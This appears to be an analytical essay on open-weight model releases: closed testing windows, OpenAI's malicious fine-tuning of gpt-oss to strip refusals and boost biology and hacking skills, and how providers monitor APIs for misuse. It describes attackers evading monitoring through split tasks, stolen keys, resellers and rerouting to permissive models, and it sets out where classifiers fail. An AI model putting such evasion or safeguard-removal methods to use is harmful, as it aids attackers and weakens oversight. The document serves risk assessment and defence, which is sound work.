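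Because Mistral announced the release date early, customers could plan and the testers knew how long they had. But it committed to the date unconditionally, before any tester had reported back. It could still have changed its plan if the testers had found something alarming, but it would have had to do so publicly and explain the change to customers who were waiting for the weights.

### Safety tests or product previews?

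| Model | Closed period began | Weights published | Length | Main use of the time | Did people test the model that was published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | Nine months | Research on misuse, bias and detection | Research partners did; the public had smaller versions |
| Stable Diffusion | Early August 2022 | 22 August 2022, after a leak | About 12 days until the leak | Beta testing | Nearly; it had slightly more training |
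| Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | About 10 days | Preparing other companies to run it | Apparently |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Commercial service, then extra safety training | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 days | Expert testing, customer feedback and more training | Only an earlier version, for most of the window |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | About 12 days | Commercial preview | Apparently |

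Of these six releases, only OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was designed mainly to gather evidence before a decision. Stability AI and Mistral combined testing with a product launch. The two Kimi windows and Muse Spark's look mostly like commercial previews, although Meta did some safety work before it published. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 had a clearer safety purpose than most, but the company could not observe ordinary users during it.

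This sorting depends largely on what the companies chose to say about themselves. A developer can also learn about misuse from a commercial preview, because it has the logs whatever its reasons for opening the service. But to base its decision on those logs, it would need to decide what to look for and what finding would stop the release. OpenAI partly did this in 2019, but Moonshot and Mistral announced their release dates on the day they opened their APIs.

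None of the six windows ended with the developer withholding the weights. This is weak evidence that windows never change a developer's mind, because cases are easier to find when the weights came out. If a company sees something worrying and keeps its model behind an API, outsiders see only another closed model, especially if the company never promised to publish it. If Meta keeps the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, for example, outsiders may never learn whether it was worried about misuse or wanted to keep selling access. OpenAI did publicly postpone an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025, but it did so to run more safety tests, not to watch how the public used the model.

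## Testing the worst case by malicious fine-tuning

In one of those safety tests, OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable of harm as they could, then measured what the altered version could do. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) described the method and results when the model came out in August. OpenAI did not release the altered weights.

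How often a model refuses harmful requests is a useful measure while the model stays behind an API, but a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight release, because attackers can train the refusals away. On a set of long questions about making biological weapons, the published version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it always refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts, about 20 per cent. Testing only the published version would not have revealed this capability.

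Refusal tests may also become more misleading as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. They call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

An attacker who has the weights can remove the model's refusals, which only uncovers what the model already knows. With enough skill and data, the attacker can also train the model on the dangerous subject itself and give it new abilities. Even a company that improves a model's general science or security skills for legitimate reasons may make it more useful to criminals.

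### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect data on dangerous subjects and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is generous, given that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At a rental price of $2 an hour per processor, that would cost about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum.

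The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues left out the third, speeding up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

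The researchers used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. One round of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging the model's general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web more effectively and gave it specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

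They then compared the fine-tuned models with o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, and also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
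|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | Planning the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
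| Professional capture-the-flag | Breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems | Not measured | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Cyber ranges | Attacking a simulated network from start to finish | Not measured | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

The three-point gap in the hacking challenges comes from the model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss. The other comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a nearly finished version. The difference is small but visible, since the model card puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too.

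The expert scores are a high standard, because they mostly represent strong experts or the answer that most experts chose. But on ProtocolQA, the models scored below even the median expert, who got 42 per cent. gpt-oss answered written questions about dangerous biology very well but was much worse at working out why an experiment had failed.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

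Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking than with biology. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better web searching. But gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and searching the web helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures came from running out of time, misusing its tools or abandoning approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge.

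The researchers tried several other ways to improve the hacking model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably set off an alarm long before then.

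### The two comparisons behind the release

OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own danger threshold, which it calls High. The model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either, even after training with what the company considered the best methods in the field.

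This is more reassuring for hacking, where o3 was well below High, than for biology, where it was close to the threshold. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 therefore had a fairly small margin of safety, and the case for that margin depended largely on one test.

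The second comparison was with models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The clearest advance was on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models even before malicious fine-tuning. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, which raised the baseline.

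OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the competing models, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with the ordinary performance of the others. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. That is the safer error for a company deciding whether to release its own model.

A developer needs both comparisons, because a model could be far more dangerous than any other open-weight model and still be below High, or be above High and no worse than something already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on the second comparison, because small advances can add up. They say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but OpenAI also considered possible threats and the available safeguards.

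### What METR checked

Before running the final experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. METR's advice was meant to improve those experiments. Before they began, METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the researchers had first tried the method. It also met the researchers to ask questions. METR published its account of the review in October 2025.

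METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI made several useful changes in response:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added training data that more closely resembled the ProtocolQA questions.
- It stated its assumptions about the attacker's skills, data and computing budget.
- It showed results for a version that had only lost its refusals, which helps readers tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

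OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's tally was eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones implemented. The sixth, which OpenAI only partly addressed, was to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to the threshold, although they can see that it scored below o3 on most tests.

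OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its reviewers and acted on 11. It declined three that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to make wider use of software that generates several attempts and picks the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information. The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by combining closed models with an open one that answers whatever they refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, since most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it doesn't show how much such a combination would help with a real attack.

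METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

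The review was also not fully independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its method after outside criticism, but weaker evidence that the method was good enough.

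### Tests since gpt-oss

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls the altered versions "refusal-suppressed variants", meant for estimating what the model can do without its safeguards. This matches the first part of OpenAI's method. Thinking Machines does not report the second part, in which OpenAI trained its own model to get better at the dangerous tasks.

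Thinking Machines reported that these versions gave no new dangerous help, but it did not publish their scores or say how much it had spent on training them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a determined attacker could easily do better. FAR.AI, one of the four outside testers, looked separately for dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking and agreed with the company's conclusion. This makes the result more credible, but the company does not say whether FAR.AI could fine-tune the model.

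If two models are equally capable, more people can misuse the one that is cheaper to run and retrain, and test scores do not capture this difference. Axios reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines was previewing Inkling-Small and would publish its weights after testing. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 30 July and reaches the same conclusion about risk as the card for Inkling. But the compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on a single high-end Nvidia processor, while Inkling needs at least four. Inkling-Small also does slightly better on some coding tests.

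Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a small open-weight model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user who was not an expert in developing language models. The report is dated May 2026, but *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, had already summarised the assessment in October 2025.

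Meta's assumption is hard to defend for open weights, because one expert can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for others to use. It also made Meta's results harder to interpret. In some hacking tests, a model described the steps in general terms instead of carrying them out, and Meta could not be sure whether the model lacked the ability or its safety training had held it back. Meta said it planned to include malicious fine-tuning in future reports.

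Outsiders can do only part of this work before the weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, tested Kimi K3 while its weights were still private and published their findings four days before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They did not report any fine-tuning, so their results show what K3 could do as Moonshot served it, and a retrained version might be able to do more.

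K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. In OpenAI's 2025 study, neither o3 nor the fine-tuned gpt-oss could finish any of five simulated attacks without help. The tests differ, but the results suggest that a finding of limited hacking ability can go out of date within a year.

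### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A developer that tries ten attacks can report the most dangerous model that those ten produced, but an untried attack might produce a more dangerous one. Apart from measurement error, the developer's result can therefore only underestimate the true worst case. OpenAI's model card describes the biology tests as a search for the model's "upper-bound capabilities" but says the hacking results "likely represent lower bounds". "Lower bound" is the more accurate description, although the result may still be an upper bound on what a less skilled attacker could achieve.

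OpenAI's best reply is that few attackers could fine-tune the model as well as it did. It used its own training software, its knowledge of the model and data that would be hard for a novice to assemble. If OpenAI could barely improve the model's hacking skills, a small criminal group probably could not do much better in the months after release. This argument is strong for most attackers but weaker for governments and large companies, and it does not rule out a small group finding a method that OpenAI had not thought of.

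The evidence from these tests also becomes weaker over time, because OpenAI had to finish testing before the release, while attackers can keep working on the same weights for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, and an attacker might gain more by dividing the work among several AI agents or by adding back the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

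The researchers looked for signs that the filtering had limited the model's ability in biology. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests but had trained on about twice as much biology-related data. The two did similarly well in biology, so restoring the missing material might not help an attacker much. This was only an indirect test, because the researchers did not restore the material and train the model again.

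Chinese developers have since shown how much a model can gain from further training. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai credits its gains to further training. The gains included a better ability to find and exploit security flaws, which Axios says the model practised in controlled environments. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also much better at hacking than K3 because of further training.

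These companies had large teams and a lot of computing power, so their results do not show what an ordinary criminal could do. But the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were public, and another well-funded company or a government could have attempted similar training. OpenAI's finding that extra training added little to gpt-oss's hacking skills should therefore not be generalized to all open-weight models.

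Casper and colleagues report that the results of an attack can change with its training data and settings, and that a safeguard may resist one attack but fail against another. There is still no standard set of attacks. They also found that defences against fine-tuning tend to do worse when outsiders test them. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences that other researchers have attacked lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The weaker results in outside tests are still a good reason to let outsiders attack a model before its release.

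Benchmark results can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. A model might do well on them and still be little help to a novice who cannot handle laboratory equipment. An experienced attacker might lack only one piece of advice, which a model that did badly on the tests could still supply.

A company that wants to release its model also has an interest in finding that its attack failed. Even without intending to deceive, it can stop searching too early, choose favourable comparisons or keep its threshold vague. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker, including the attacker's skills, money and time, before testing. OpenAI was fairly clear about skills and money but did not say how long its attacker would have. Publishing the danger threshold in advance would also help, because the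 company could not adjust it after seeing the results.

Even an honest and thorough developer may find it hard to conclude that a model is safe. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. As models improve, more of them will be this hard to judge.

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. It shows the developer at least one way to push its model past the danger threshold, whereas a failed attack shows only that some current methods do not work on that version. A developer that keeps training its model while serving it only through an API should therefore attack the final version, even if an earlier one passed.

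### Capability against intent and frequency

Malicious fine-tuning can reveal a danger that nobody has yet tried to exploit. While a model is available only through an API, its provider may see no requests for help with a biological weapon, or may see a few and watch the model refuse them. Either way, the provider does not learn how much the model could have helped. Fine-tuning can directly measure what the model can do without its safeguards, while API monitoring mostly shows how people use it with those safeguards in place.

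But fine-tuning cannot show how many people want to misuse a model or what they want to do with it. The harm from a given kind of misuse depends on how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes. A fine-tuning test mainly helps developers estimate the chance of success. For example, it might show that a model could write persuasive fraudulent messages, but not whether ten people or ten million would use it for that.

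Malicious fine-tuning also tests only for the dangers that the testers chose. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Testing whether such a generator could help build a weapon would not have revealed this use. A provider monitoring its users might have seen people trying to make such images before it released the weights.

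## What a provider can see while it serves the model

A provider with a public API may receive millions of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, so to learn about misuse it has to find the few accounts worth investigating. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is responsible if the evidence allows, bans the accounts and improves the safeguards. Some misuse gets through at every stage of this process.

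### From a logged request to a ban

Suppose a customer asks a model to write a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser. The provider's servers would normally record the request and the answer, along with the account, the time and the network address. How long the provider keeps these records matters, because an early request may look suspicious only after a later one. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, its investigators cannot check what the customer was doing six weeks ago.

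Some requests never enter the log. Businesses with confidential material can often get a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep the content. Other people use the model through a cloud company or another firm's application. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that companies hosting a model may be able to monitor its use. But the developer then depends on them to look for misuse and report it.

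Resellers and thieves hide the end user more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One account relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Other attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so their requests appeared under the customer's name.

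Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI of forwarding almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi. If a developer did this before releasing its model's weights, some of the evidence it collected would be about another company's model.

Next, a classifier, a program trained to recognise harmful text, automatically scores each request or answer. Anthropic runs classifiers on both, before or after Claude's response reaches the user. A classifier would probably flag the password program, although a security firm testing a client's computers might ask for the same thing.

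A harmful project can also consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Anthropic described an Iranian malware developer who broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the ordinary-looking tasks. A Russian buyer seeking goods with military uses asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, none of which looked unusual on its own.

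In biology, even a complete and honest description may not reveal a user's intent. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifier, designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, hardly interfered. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent from such highly technical requests.

The provider then tries to link the flagged account to others, for example through shared payment cards, network addresses or wording. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to group conversations by subject. Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. These methods can reveal a project spread over many sessions. Anthropic found that one producer of fake news in Bangladesh was rotating through 29 accounts.

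Linking the parts of an operation is much harder when attackers spread the work over several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to play the lonely singles, and used other companies' models to suggest replies for paid human workers and to make profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the fraud.

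Finally, a person has to read the flagged conversations and decide what to do, which can take a lot of staff time. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of someone who, eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police and decided that the case fell short of the company's threshold, an imminent and credible risk (Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* attributes its description of the debate to the *Wall Street Journal*).

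The killer had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the killer's name (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the right person among a vast number of users, but OpenAI could not tell what that person would do.

A ban also warns the user and ends the observation, so the provider does not learn how the project would have developed. Leaving the account open would produce better evidence, but the provider would then be helping someone it believes to be dangerous.

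### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose a model has 10 million users during its waiting period, and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It flags 90 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users are malicious, even though the classifier is very accurate, because there are about 100,000 innocent users for every malicious one.

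The example's error rate of 0.1 per cent per user is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because many classifiers judge one message at a time. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 and everybody sent 100 messages, it would flag about 9.5 per cent of innocent users, or 950,000 people, assuming its errors were independent. In practice the errors would probably cluster among people such as security researchers, so the number would be lower.

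Even 10,090 flags are too many for a small developer. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 2,500 hours to review. Finishing within a three-week window would require 21 investigators working on nothing else for 40 hours a week. A team of five could review 2,400 of the flagged accounts in that time and, if it chose them at random, would expect to reach only about 21 of the 100 malicious users. Some reviews would also take longer than 15 minutes, which might be enough to recognise a student's homework but is too short to trace a criminal network.

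The developer could shorten the list with a second check. If that check kept 90 per cent of the malicious users and only 1 per cent of the innocent ones, 81 malicious and 100 innocent users would remain. Five people could investigate that list properly, but the two checks would have missed 19 of the original 100 malicious users. The calculation assumes the two checks make different mistakes, but a security researcher whose questions trigger the first check will often trigger the second.

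A small developer may have fewer users, which would leave it with fewer flagged accounts to review but also less evidence of misuse. With 100,000 users and the same proportions, the classifier would wrongly flag about 100 people, whom one investigator could review in a week, and there would be only one malicious user to find.

The same classifier works much better on common misuse. If 100,000 of the 10 million users were spammers, it would catch 90,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 other people, so about nine in ten flags would be correct.

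### Three cases from the threat reports

Large providers publish accounts of some of the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners, investment experts and police officers, and to translate messages to targets. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and has not said whether its own systems had already flagged the accounts or how long the network had been operating. The scammers' messages suggested they had dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

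Anthropic could document more of the damage from a hacking campaign in the spring of 2026, in which a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors, and published a tool for looking up people linked to a political movement.

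Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed this campaign. A month is longer than Mistral's 23-day window and about three times as long as Kimi K3's, so a similar attack could begin during either window and still be running when the developer published the weights.

In the third case, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform had hidden its users' conversations behind a zero-data-retention service. Anthropic does not say how long the platform had been running.

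Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and checked that they no longer reached Claude. Anthropic found evidence that the research was continuing, but it reported no injury or release of a virus, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The case also shows that a fall in alarming requests can be misleading, because users may have taken those requests elsewhere.

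Google has more sources of information than most model developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Google's Gemini models, the company's own research, and its security firm Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. The report describes an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. Google found the exploit before a planned mass attack and may have prevented the attack. A small developer with only its own API logs would be much less likely to connect a request to an attack.

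### Attempts, assistance and harm

These reports mix evidence of attempts, assistance and harm. An attempt is a request for help with something harmful. Assistance means the model's answer made the person better able to do it, and harm means somebody suffered as a result. API logs record attempts best. To judge assistance, the provider also has to work out whether the answer was correct and whether the user could easily have found it elsewhere. Harm usually happens where the provider cannot see it. For example, Anthropic writes of influence operations that "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live".

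A group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen illustrates the difference. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, so those were only attempts. But Claude did help write guidance software for a rocket, which was assistance. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

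A model can help a lot with an operation that causes little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic examined drew little response from real readers. A single customer can matter more than thousands of others. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not shut it down.

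Investigators sometimes have to rely on what users say about their own success. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. People writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the campaign's published material came from employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A search of ChatGPT's logs for propaganda would have missed that material.

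When a provider is deciding whether to release weights, blocked attempts at misuse are still useful evidence of demand, because the safeguards that blocked them may not work after the release. Confirmed harm is stronger evidence, but a provider that waits for it will miss harmful projects that take longer than the API-only period.

### What a few weeks can record

A waiting period is best at revealing misuse that is frequent, visible in the text and quick to cause harm. The cases in the threat reports suggest roughly the following differences between types of misuse.

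| Misuse | How common is it? | Is it visible in the requests? | When might harm follow? | What would a short window probably show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and simple fraud | Very common | Usually | Within days | A fair picture of its scale |
| Sexual deepfakes | Common | Usually | Almost at once | Many attempts, if the filters do not deter people |
| Hacking | Fairly common | Partly, but defenders ask similar things | Within hours or weeks | Some attacks and many ambiguous requests |
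| Covert propaganda | Fairly common | Partly | Over weeks or months | The writing, but little of its influence |
| Weapons development | Rare | Often disguised | After months or years | Fragments, or nothing at all |

Even easily visible misuse can go unrecorded if nobody looks for it. Stability AI ran a large beta test of Stable Diffusion, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no report that the beta included deliberate testing for non-consensual sexual images. People soon used the released model to make such images.

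Strong filters can also hide demand. OpenAI had launched the image generator DALL-E 2 four months earlier, filtering prompts and images and suspending suspicious users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make such images of particular people on a large scale. That is good for the public, but a developer looking only at finished images would have had little warning of what people wanted to make.

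Users who wait before misusing a model are harder to recognise. Anthropic found a group of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones. They had opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the project until mid-May, so an investigator who checked the group in March would have found only ordinary programming work. They never used eight of their nine accounts for anything but ordinary freelance work.

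A provider may also not see the last steps of a project. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, so it could continue testing its designs after the ban. When a user stops asking questions, the provider may be unable to tell whether the user gave up or no longer needed the model.

### What providers do not publish

The figures that providers publish most regularly are counts of banned accounts. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign about people losing access to their accounts, cites Anthropic's figures for the second half: 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans.

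Bans thus roughly doubled in six months. Misuse may have increased, but Anthropic may also have gained users or become better at finding fake accounts. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing how many accounts Anthropic was monitoring. The appeals do not show what share of bans were mistaken either. About 3 per cent of appeals succeeded, but there were fewer than four appeals for every 100 bans. People banned by mistake may not bother to appeal, and a criminal with dozens of spare accounts has little reason to.

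Threat reports cannot fill this gap because the companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Anthropic comes closer to a systematic count in biology, where it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it did not publish how many accounts or conversations it searched, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

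None of these reports estimates how much misuse the provider missed, but outside tips give some indication. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Anthropic might have found both by itself later, but a developer with a three-week window may not have time to do so. It may also have no outside researchers watching its new model.

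A developer could measure some of the misuse it misses by asking testers to pose as malicious users without telling the monitoring team which accounts are theirs. If the team found 19 of 20 test accounts, a waiting period with little detected misuse would be more reassuring than if it found eight. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse that the testers imitated. For outsiders to interpret the result, the developer would also need to publish how many people used the model, what share of their requests it logged and how many flagged accounts its staff reviewed.

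## How likely a short window is to reveal rare catastrophic misuse

A provider may see nobody trying to build a biological weapon during a three-week window. How much this shows about the risk of such misuse depends on the window's detection power, which is the probability that the window would reveal a given kind of misuse if that misuse would occur. This probability is low for the rarest and most harmful kinds.

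### Calculating detection power

Suppose people make an average of r serious attempts at catastrophic misuse per year, and the provider recognises a share s of them through monitoring. Over a window of T years, the provider will recognise r × s × T attempts on average.

To find the chance of recognising at least one, imagine cutting the window into n very short intervals. Each has a chance of about rsT/n of containing a recognised attempt, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rsT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rsT), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rsT. The detection power is therefore:

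1 − exp(−rsT)

If there is one attempt a year and monitoring recognises half of all attempts, then r = 1 and s = 0.5. Mistral's 23-day window was 0.063 years long, so rsT was about 0.03 and the detection power about 3 per cent. An 11-day window, roughly the length of each of Moonshot's two, has a 1.5 per cent chance of revealing an attempt. The chance rises to 22 per cent for six months and 31 per cent for nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release. A 95 per cent chance requires an rsT of about 3, which means a window of about six years.

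Better monitoring would help only a little. Even if the provider recognised every attempt, the 23-day figure would rise to just 6 per cent, because most 23-day periods would contain no attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts arrive independently and at a constant average rate, and that monitoring is equally likely to recognise each one. It also ignores false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes similar assumptions in its model of misuse by novices, which has a fixed number of independent attempts spread evenly over the year. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative.

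Nobody knows the true value of r. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. Estimates of the risk therefore rest on expert judgement, which nobody can check against past attacks. The rate of one attempt a year is only an illustration. If the true rate were one attempt a century, a 23-day window would have a 0.03 per cent chance of revealing one.

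There is slightly more evidence about s. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public incidents in which AI systems failed and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Alerts caught about half of the failures, but that figure probably overstates the share of misuse they would catch, because attackers try to hide and the sample contains only failures that somebody eventually noticed. A provider can raise s by flagging more requests, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that stricter detection can flag too many harmless requests, slow the service down or cost too much.

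### What silence rules out

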